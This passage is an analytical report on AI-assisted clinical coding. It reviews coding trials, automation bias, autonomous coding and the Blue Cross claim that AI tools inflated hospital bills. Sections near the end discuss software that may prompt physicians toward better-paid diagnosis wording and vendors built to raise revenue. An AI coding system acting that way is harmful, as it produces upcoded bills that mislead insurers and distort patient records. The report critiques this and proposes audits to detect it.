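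### Thirteen weeks in a Taiwanese hospital

Dai and colleagues ran their trial in Kaohsiung from October to December 2024, using models they had trained on the hospital's own charts. Each week, a random schedule assigned each coder to code manually or with suggestions from BioMistral, PubMedGPT-2 or HAN, an older kind of neural network. The coders knew whether they had AI help but not which model it came from. Software recorded the time from opening the coding screen to clicking "save".

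Eleven certified coders enrolled. One, who was close to retirement, refused to use the AI interface and withdrew. The remaining ten had an average of 12 years' experience. The analysis covers 10,688 charts.

Coding was faster with all three models than without AI. PubMedGPT-2 saved the most time, followed by BioMistral and then HAN. Dai and colleagues call the reduction substantial but give its size only in a graph. Oddly, the models' accuracy doesn't follow the same order. The table uses each model's precision and recall on the trial's charts to work out what a coder would see for a chart with five reference codes.

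| Model | Precision | Recall | Codes suggested | Wrong | Missed | Time saved | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedGPT-2 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 3.0 | 0.9 | 2.9 | Most | Second |
| BioMistral | 0.78 | 0.73 | 4.6 | 1.0 | 1.4 | Second | Highest |
| HAN | 0.34 | 0.17 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 4.2 | Least | Lowest |

PubMedGPT-2 missed more than half of the codes but saved coders the most time. HAN missed five out of six, but coders were still faster with it than without it. The short lists may simply have been quick to check. A more worrying possibility is that coders stopped looking once they had a plausible list, and so recorded fewer codes. Comparing the number of codes recorded per chart with and without AI would help show whether this happened, but the main results don't include that comparison.

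The speed-up may not all come from the models either. If the four ways of working had taken equal turns, coders would have used AI on about 75% of charts every month. Instead, they used it on 37% in October, 80% in November and 91% in December. Manual charts were therefore concentrated at the start and AI charts at the end, so anything else that made coding faster over those months would make the AI look more helpful. The analysis doesn't adjust for the week. Dai and colleagues acknowledge this and advise against reading the times as a clean causal estimate. The trial also ended before the rotation was complete because Taiwan was changing to a new edition of the code list.

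The statistical tests treat every chart as an independent observation, although the same ten people coded all of them. With more than 10,000 charts, even a small difference will be statistically significant in such a test, but that doesn't show that ten other coders would save as much.

According to the abstract, the AI-assisted workflows maintained accuracy, but the main results don't compare the coders' accuracy with and without AI. The models were scored against the codes that the hospital's coders assigned, so if a coder accepted a wrong suggestion, it was counted as correct. Checking whether accuracy was maintained would have required an independent coder to recode a sample of charts without knowing which ones had involved AI.

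Lu, Liou and colleagues (2025), in *Application of Clinical Department–Specific AI-Assisted Coding Using Taiwan Diagnosis-Related Groups*, had already checked an earlier HAN tool at the same hospital. They compared its output with a coder's on 2,632 charts from February to April 2023, excluding stays with procedures. Depending on the month, the tool got every code right on 11% to 20% of charts and missed the main diagnosis on 24% to 32%. One of the researchers, a professional coder, judged the output and could see the tool's codes while doing so.

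During the later trial, a short survey popped up at random while coders worked and collected 1,947 ratings. Coders with under ten years' experience were less satisfied with the tools than those with over 25, the opposite of what Dai and colleagues had expected. They propose that experienced coders can use the suggestions to check their own judgment, while junior coders may be unsure whether to trust them. This is plausible, but the trial had only ten coders, so one or two unhappy people in these small experience groups could have produced the pattern. HAN had the lowest ratings even though it highlighted the words behind each of its codes, so showing the evidence didn't make up for poor suggestions.

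### Long and short notes in Scandinavia

The other trial, reported in *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Clinical Coding Practice in Scandinavia* (Chomutare, Svenning and colleagues, 2025), tested Easy-ICD, a Norwegian tool that suggests five to seven codes for a note and leaves the choice to the coder. If one code is right, at least four are wrong, so the trial tests fairly directly how low-precision suggestions work when a human checks them. Of the more than 100 coders invited, 17 enrolled and 15 provided usable data, 11 of them with more than five years' experience.

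Each participant coded 20 Swedish discharge summaries from a gastrointestinal department in one online session. The first ten averaged about 307 words and the other ten about 166. Nine people coded the long notes by hand and the short ones with the tool. The other six did the reverse.

| | By hand | With Easy-ICD |
|---|---|---|
| Long notes, median time | 270 seconds | 121.5 seconds |
| Short notes, median time | 101.5 seconds | 119 seconds |
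| Long notes, accuracy | 62% | 67% |
| Short notes, accuracy | 60% | 70% |

The difference in time was statistically significant only for the long notes. Chomutare and colleagues conclude that such tools help most with longer texts.

Another possible explanation is that different people coded the long notes with and without the tool. The notes were in Swedish, and five of the six people who had the tool for the long notes were Swedish, while six of the nine who coded them by hand were Norwegian. The mostly Swedish group was faster on the long notes, where it had the tool, and also on the short notes, where it didn't. If the tool saves the same number of seconds on any note, and one group is faster than the other by a fixed amount, the four medians imply that the tool saved about 66 seconds per note and that the mostly Swedish group was about 83 seconds faster. This calculation is rough, and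 the tool may well help more on long notes, but the trial can't separate the effect of note length from the difference between the groups.

Neither difference in accuracy was statistically significant. On the long notes, the result is compatible with anything from the tool making coders 11 percentage points less accurate to making them 20 points more accurate. One senior Swedish coder set the reference codes and could discuss difficult cases with a Norwegian colleague. This is better than scoring coders against their own choices, though a second coder might have disagreed about some notes.

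Easy-ICD also covers only the 415 digestive-disease codes it was trained on. Choosing among five to seven related codes is easier than checking 13 codes from anywhere in ICD-10-CM. Unlike Easy-ICD, the tool in an earlier Taiwanese study that Chomutare and colleagues cite did not speed coders up, but the coders' median F1 rose from 0.83 to 0.92.

### Coders who did worse than the software

A small Chinese study, *Optimising the paradigms of human AI collaborative clinical coding* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2024), suggests that the benefit of AI suggestions depends on who checks them. Nine coders worked on the same ten records, either by hand, with a plain list of AI suggestions, or with a fuller system that also highlighted evidence and showed similar past cases. Coding took roughly 30% to 40% less time with either kind of AI help.

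Senior and junior coders using the fuller system did better than both the software alone and people working by hand. Interns, who had less than a year's experience, improved a lot with AI but still did slightly worse than the software alone, so some of their changes must have made the list worse. There were nine coders, about one for each combination of the three experience levels and three ways of working, so individual ability could explain much of this.

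The coders also told Gao and colleagues that they would rather have more suggestions, even if that meant more wrong ones. Gao and colleagues think the coders may have limited trust in the software and want to avoid searching for codes. This preference gives some support for favoring recall, at least among people who can tell which suggestions to drop.

### Wrong suggestions that coders accept

A coder may approve a suggested code that is wrong and that they would not have chosen on their own. Researchers call this automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as relying too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. No published study seems to have measured this bias directly in clinical coders.

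The clearest measurements come from medical imaging. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The experimenters planted the errors, and a real product might make fewer errors or more obvious ones.

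Pathologists did better in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), which found a 7% rate of automation bias, defined as giving up a correct judgment after wrong AI advice. They had made their own assessments before seeing the AI's advice, which may have protected them. A coder who opens a chart with the codes already filled in has no such assessment to compare with the suggestions.

In a randomized experiment cited by the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people checked AI-made labels and were less likely to fix a wrong label when fixing it took extra work. Coding software can easily create the same situation, because accepting a code may take one click while replacing it means searching the Index and the Tabular List.

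A more accurate model does not necessarily solve this. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* notes that highly accurate automation is known to increase automation bias, because people get out of the habit of checking. Training people about the problem and prompting them to verify had done little to reduce it. A coder used to rejecting nine codes on every chart will expect errors, but may stop looking for them if they appear on only one chart in ten. Explanations from the model may not help either, as *The Anatomy of Evidence* (2025), a study of coding models that show their evidence, warns that they can lead to too much trust.

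Chomutare and colleagues logged whether participants accepted, changed or ignored each suggestion, but they don't report the results. Researchers could use those logs to compare how often people accepted a wrong code with how often people working by hand chose the same wrong code for the same note. The difference would directly estimate the harm from suggestions. Researchers could also plant wrong codes in a sample of charts, as the mammogram experiment did, if someone removed them before billing.

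Neither trial could show whether coders lose skill by using the tool. Easy-ICD participants took part in a single session, and the other trial lasted only 13 weeks. A hospital could find out by having coders work without the tool for a few days each year and comparing their accuracy with earlier results. The question matters most for new coders, who may never learn to code difficult charts unaided and would then be poor judges of the software.

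### Coding without a reviewer

In most published studies, a person approves the codes. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found 11 on administrative work such as coding and note-taking. In all 11, a person had to review and approve the output. Only three measured time or speed objectively.

Some companies sell what they call autonomous coding, in which charts go to billing with no human step. The line between this and human-reviewed coding can be blurred. *What is autonomous coding*, from the coding-software company Solventum, describes a 2023 conference presentation about an organization that had trained its emergency-department coders not to review the software's codes if they met certain criteria. The coders still opened every record and clicked "accept", so they were approving codes they had not reviewed.

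Nym, which sells autonomous coding, says its product codes eligible visits without routine review, sends exceptions to coders, and links each code to the supporting text. It also says audits are still necessary. Independent audit results for such systems don't seem to be public.

How a system chooses which charts to send to a human coder could matter as much as its average accuracy. Chen, Hsu and Chen (2026), in *Revenue-sensitive evaluation of AI-assisted ICD-10-CM coding and human-AI collaboration*, simulated such a review process with the classifier PLM-ICD on MIMIC-IV, assuming that a reviewer perfectly corrected 20% of hospital stays. Micro F1 rose from 0.593 to 0.679 when the reviewer took the stays on which the classifier was least confident, and to 0.678 when the stays were chosen at random, so the classifier's confidence was almost useless for choosing which stays to review. It helped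 somewhat more when the reviewer took half of them.

Real reviewers would do worse than these figures suggest. Chen, Hsu and Chen got a better F1, 0.742, by choosing the 20% according to estimated payment risk, but it fell to 0.698 if reviewers missed 30% of the errors in front of them. The simulation also leaves out new mistakes that reviewers make, and the Chinese interns apparently made some.

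Hospitals could most plausibly drop the review for routine visits, and the South Australian network already codes its dialysis visits automatically. For more varied visits, a hospital could have coders recode a random sample of the unreviewed charts each month without seeing the software's codes. The sample has to include charts that the software coded with full confidence, because nobody will otherwise check them.

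## Extra codes on hospital bills: overbilling or fuller coding

A wrong code that a coder misses ends up on a bill, where it may change nothing or add thousands of dollars. Blue Cross Blue Shield insurers say AI tools have already added nearly $1 billion to their hospital costs without a matching rise in treatment. Hospitals and the companies that sell the tools reply that patients are sicker and that the software records conditions that used to go uncoded.

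### How one code changes the payment

Medicare pays hospitals a fixed amount for most inpatient stays. A program called a grouper reads the codes on the claim and puts the stay into one payment group, known as a diagnosis-related group or DRG. There are 768 groups in the current fiscal year, according to HFMA's *FY 2027 Final IPPS MS-DRG Rate Comparison to FY 2026 Rates*, from an association of hospital finance staff. Each group has a weight, which reflects the average resources its patients need compared with all Medicare patients. Before adjustments for things like local wages:

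Payment = base rate × weight

Many operations have three groups, depending on whether the claim lists a major complication, an ordinary complication or neither. CMS keeps the lists of codes that count as each. Major bowel operations, for example, fall into groups 329 to 331 in CMS's *ICD-10-CM/PCS MS-DRG v44.0 Definitions Manual*.

For the current year, CMS proposed base rates of $6,967.87 for operating costs and $545.22 for capital costs (Wisconsin Hospital Association's *Inpatient PPS Rule Brief FFY 2027 Proposed Rule* (2026)), or about $7,500 together. The weights below are round numbers for illustration. CMS publishes the official weights as a spreadsheet on its *FY 2027 IPPS Final Rule Home Page* (2026).

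| Group | Secondary diagnoses on the claim | Illustrative weight | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 331 | No listed complication | 1.7 | $12,750 |
| 330 | At least one complication | 2.5 | $18,750 |
| 329 | At least one major complication | 4.9 | $36,750 |

If a patient has a bowel operation and also has high blood pressure (I10), the stay goes into group 331, because I10 isn't on either list. If the claim also has D62, anemia from acute blood loss, the stay moves to group 330 and the hospital gets $6,000 more. A second complication of the same level would not raise the payment further.

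F1 does not measure how an extra code changes the payment. Suppose the reference coding for a bowel operation has five codes, none of them a listed complication, and a model assigns all five plus one false code. Its precision is 0.83 and its F1 is 0.91, whichever false code it added. A false I10 does not change the payment, but a false D62 costs the insurer $6,000.

A model can also cause underbilling. If D62 is one of the five reference codes and the model misses only that one, its F1 is still 0.89, but the hospital loses $6,000 it was owed. Missing codes also make health statistics less accurate and leave the next clinician with an incomplete history. They can make a hospital's death rate look worse than it should, because its patients seem healthier in the records than they were.

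A tester could measure the effect on payment by running the model's codes and the reference codes through the grouper and comparing the results. Overpayments and underpayments need separate totals. If ten stays are overpaid by $6,000 each and ten are underpaid by $6,000 each, the net error is zero even though twenty bills are wrong.

### The Blue Cross analysis

The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association represents 31 insurers that cover more than 100 million people. On September 24, 2026, it released an analysis of their inpatient bills (Niasse, 2026, *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs*, Reuters). Compared with 2023, more intensive billing added $942 million over 2024 and 2025. About 69% of that, $653 million, came from secondary diagnoses. The total is less than $5 per member per year.

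Among patients having major bowel surgery, billing for partial intestinal blockage rose 55% between early 2023 and late 2025, and billing for acidosis (too much acid in the body) rose 33%. The association says treatment didn't increase to match. For example, more patients were diagnosed with anemia, but blood transfusions did not increase. Luke Chalker, a senior vice president at the association, said this suggests that AI is finding "more billable conditions, not sicker patients".

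The September brief presumably used a method similar to that of an earlier one from the association's data partner, Blue Health Intelligence. That earlier brief, *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026), used claims from April 2022 to March 2025 and kept only the payment groups that have tiers. It classified a stay as complex if its group required a complication. It then compared the cost of the later stays with what they would have cost if the share of complex stays had remained at its earlier level.

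If the complex share of 1,000 bowel operations rises from 47% to 60%, hospitals are paid the higher rate for 130 more stays. With the illustrative payments above, the difference is $6,000 per stay, so the estimate of extra spending is $780,000. The estimate would be the same if the patients really had become sicker, so the comparison with treatment is needed to rule that out.

Wennberg and colleagues made that comparison for anemia after childbirth. They split hospitals by how fast their use of D62 had grown:

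| Hospitals | Births with D62, spring 2022 | Births with D62, early 2025 | Births with a transfusion, spring 2022 | Births with a transfusion, early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D62 up by more than 30% | 4.0% | 12.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| All others | 7.9% | 8.2% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

The brief describes transfusions as relatively flat, though they rose by half in the first group. But coded anemia tripled, so there were far fewer transfusions per diagnosis by the end. The first group also started well below the other hospitals, so some of its rise in coded anemia could be catching up. Catching up could explain a rise to about 8%, but not to 12.3% unless the other hospitals were missing cases too.

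Transfusion is also a narrow test for anemia, since doctors often treat milder cases with iron, which a hospital claim may not itemize. The comparison shows that most of the added diagnoses were either milder cases or not anemia at all, but it doesn't show which.

One Blue Cross insurer audited charts from births at a hospital system where the share coded with D62 had risen from 2.9% to 23.5% in two years. Fewer than 20% of the audited cases met clinical criteria for the diagnosis. This is the strongest evidence of overbilling in the brief, but the system was one of the largest outliers in the country and the insurer ran the audit itself. The brief doesn't give the number of charts audited or indicate whether the system used AI.

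### What claims can show about AI

An insurer can't tell from a claim whether a person or a program chose the codes. Wennberg and colleagues link the increase to AI based on its timing, surveys of hospitals and vendors' press releases. In one survey from late 2024, 45% of 43 nonprofit respondents were testing or using autonomous coding. The researchers didn't compare hospitals that had the tools with hospitals that didn't.

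The rise in complex stays only loosely matches the timing of AI adoption. In the 10% of hospitals with the fastest growth, the share of complex stays rose from 46.8% in spring 2022 to 59.8% in early 2025. More than half of that rise came by the end of 2023, when the share reached 54.2%, and the brief treats that period as a baseline before significant AI use. Federal inspectors found a similar trend in Medicare bills from 2014 to 2019, before hospitals had language models.

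Vendors' advertising is better evidence that the tools raise bills. The brief cites one company's claim that its software finds $11.3 million a year in new revenue for McLaren Health Care, and another company's claim that coding complexity rose 4% at John Muir Health. Companies have a reason to pick their best customers for these case studies, and the figures don't show whether the added codes were correct.

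### How hospitals and billing companies reply

The American Hospital Association (AHA) had already called the accusation unsubstantiated in August. Its *Fact Sheet* (2026) gives other reasons for rising complexity, including an aging population, more chronic disease, changes in coding rules, and simpler cases moving to outpatient care. The AHA also says that AI makes coding more precise and that people still validate the results.

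The outpatient argument is stronger than it may look. If 47 of 100 stays are complex and 22 of the simple cases move to outpatient care, 47 of the remaining 78 are complex, or 60%, even though no hospital has changed how it codes. It's unlikely that so many cases moved in three years, but even a smaller shift would make the insurers' estimate too high. The shift to outpatient care can't explain the anemia figures, because births didn't move out of hospitals on that scale.

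The other arguments are weaker. Aging matters less here because most people with private insurance are under 65. The association also cites a rise of about 5% in hospitals' case-mix index between 2019 and 2024 as evidence of sicker patients. CMS calculates that index from the payment groups on the claims, so more aggressive coding would raise it too.

National trends also don't explain why some hospitals changed so much more than others. Razia Hashmi, the Blue Cross association's vice president of clinical affairs, makes this point in Muoio (2026), *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*. Hashmi accepts that there "may be an element of correct coding" but thinks the more likely explanation is upcoding, which means billing with codes that pay more than the record supports.

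Billing companies argue that their tools correct years of under-documentation and that the billing system is at fault (LaPointe, 2026, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*). They have a point about missing codes, since Searle and colleagues found high blood pressure uncoded in 16% of cases in MIMIC-III. Hospitals can also find more anemia without AI. According to RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective*, not all documentation teams, the staff who check physicians' notes for missing diagnoses, review births, but those that do often record anemia from blood loss, especially after cesarean sections.

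If the companies are right, the data should show no change in treatment. A patient with mild anemia gets iron tablets, as before, and the only change is a code on the claim. The bill still goes up because the price of each tier reflects the patients who were in it when hospitals coded fewer conditions. Medicare recalculates its weights every year, so if milder cases keep moving into a higher tier, that tier's weight should eventually fall. Until then, the hospitals that code the most gain at the expense of the rest.

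### What each side stands to gain

Hospitals gain revenue from added codes, and vendors promise that revenue when they sell their products. One advertises a return of five dollars for every dollar spent.

Insurers gain when they can reject codes. The American Hospital Association says some use automated programs to cut payments without reading the chart, and often reverse the cuts on appeal. A study that attributes higher bills to AI helps insurers justify such programs. The chief executive of the insurer Centene has also complained that in some places patients who come in with a fever "all of a sudden all have sepsis", according to PYMNTS's *AI Deployed by Both Hospitals and Insurers in Payment War*.

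Insurers benefit from extra diagnoses in Medicare Advantage, the program in which the government pays private plans more for sicker members. The hospital association cites a 2025 estimate by Medicare's advisory commission that upcoding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to these plans. This is a good reason not to treat insurers as neutral judges of coding, though it doesn't show that hospitals code correctly.

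### When an added code is proper

Under the official coding guidelines, a secondary diagnosis belongs on a hospital claim only if clinicians evaluated, tested for or treated the condition, or if it lengthened the stay or required more nursing care. Coders can't code an abnormal test result as a diagnosis unless the clinician indicates that it is clinically significant. If the clinician ordered more tests or treatment because of the result, the coder may ask whether to add a diagnosis.

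Suppose a patient's hemoglobin drops after surgery. If the surgeon doesn't mention it, there is no code for it. If the surgeon writes "postoperative anemia", the code is D64.9, which doesn't raise the payment tier. If the surgeon writes "postoperative anemia due to acute blood loss", the code is D62, which does raise it. Software breaks the rule if it assigns D62 from the lab value alone. Asking the surgeon about the result may be allowed, but a prompt that suggests the better-paid wording can change what the surgeon writes.

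A correctly coded diagnosis can still be wrong. Coders don't question physicians' diagnoses, so a chart can justify D62 under the coding rules and still fail an audit like the Blue Cross insurer's. The coders, the physicians or the software could have been at fault in that audit.

### Who is liable

The main law for bills to federal programs is the False Claims Act. McGuireWoods' *AI-Assisted Billing Could Create FCA Pitfalls* (2026), a law firm's guide for providers, explains that the act covers anyone who knowingly submits a false claim that matters to the government's decision to pay. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard, so a hospital can be liable without intending fraud, but a software error alone isn't enough to make it liable.

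The government will hold the hospital or clinic responsible regardless of its contract with the vendor. Many contracts put all compliance duties on the customer, and some also require the customer to cover the vendor's losses from billing errors. The False Claims Act also covers those who cause others to submit false claims, so a vendor may be liable too.

Test results can become evidence of what a hospital knew. The Veradigm model, for example, had a precision of 0.32 in its expert review. A hospital that saw such a result and billed the codes unchecked would have difficulty claiming it didn't know about the errors. McGuireWoods makes a similar point about logs of overridden warnings. It also warns that the "clean claim" rates of over 98% that some vendors advertise measure only whether insurers accepted the claims, not whether the codes were right.

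The Blue Cross figures come from private insurance, which the False Claims Act generally doesn't cover. Billing disputes with private insurers depend more on contracts, audits and other fraud laws.

### Government action in 2026

US authorities have warned about AI-assisted coding, but prosecutors don't seem to have announced a case in 2026 over a hospital's use of AI to assign diagnosis codes.

In February, the health department's inspector general published compliance guidance for Medicare Advantage. According to Snell & Wilmer's *When the Algorithm Cuts Both Ways* (2026), the guidance lists queries to physicians through electronic records, including AI-generated prompts, as potentially abusive and recommends auditing diagnoses before and after submission. In its model integrity agreement, a contract that companies often sign when they settle fraud cases, the inspector general now asks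 them to identify where they use AI and verify what it produces, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Straight from the Source* (2026).

The year's enforcement cases concerned other conduct. In June, the Justice Department charged 455 people over $6.5 billion in alleged false claims. The first prosecution from its new data center, announced at the same time, involved behavioral health services that nobody had provided. In August, the home-health company Monogram agreed to pay $2.4 million over allegations that it had inflated diagnosis codes. *Monogram Health to pay $2.4M to settle Medicare Advantage upcoding allegations* (Mukherjee, 2026) describes no role for AI.

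The closest precedent is an older case in which University of Colorado Health paid $23 million to settle government allegations that its automated system had assigned the wrong procedure codes to emergency visits. *Avoiding False Claims Act Landmines in AI-Assisted Coding and Medical Billing* (Ruttinger, 2025) discusses the settlement.

In September, Mehmet Oz, who oversees Medicare as CMS administrator, warned that AI would "turbocharge" billing and raise costs in the short term, but argued that long-term savings would justify the increase (Hughes, 2026, *AI will inflate healthcare costs before lowering them, Oz says*).

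### What would settle the dispute

The most direct test is a blind audit. Researchers would take a random sample of stays from several hospitals, not just outliers, and have each chart coded twice, once with the tool and once without. Independent coders and a physician would then judge every code on which the two lists differ, without knowing which list it came from. They would also look for conditions that both lists missed. For each code that only the tool's list contains, there are three main possibilities:

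| What the reviewers find | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The physician documented the condition, and the tests and treatment support it | Fuller coding |
| The physician documented it, but the clinical evidence doesn't support it | A doubtful diagnosis, perhaps prompted by software |
| The physician never documented it | A coding error |

With 200 added codes, the margin of error for the share that is correct would be at most about 7 percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish a tool whose added codes are mostly correct from one that does as badly as the outlier hospital system, where fewer than one in five diagnoses held up. The researchers should also run both lists through the grouper, since a tool could add many correct codes that don't affect payment and a few wrong ones that raise it a lot.

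This audit wouldn't work for AI scribes, which listen to a visit and draft the note, because they change the chart itself. To test a scribe, a hospital could randomly assign it to some clinicians and not others, then compare the diagnoses of both groups' patients with their lab results and treatment.

Insurers could improve their own studies if hospitals told them when each tool went live. Hospitals adopt tools at different times, so a jump in complex stays after each start date would be much better evidence of the tools' effect than a national trend.

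Hospitals could also publish how often the software's suggestions lower a payment. Software built to make coding accurate should sometimes recommend removing an unsupported complication. If nearly all of its suggestions raise the bill, either the hospital's coders were omitting a very large number of conditions and almost never adding false ones, or the software is built mainly to increase revenue.
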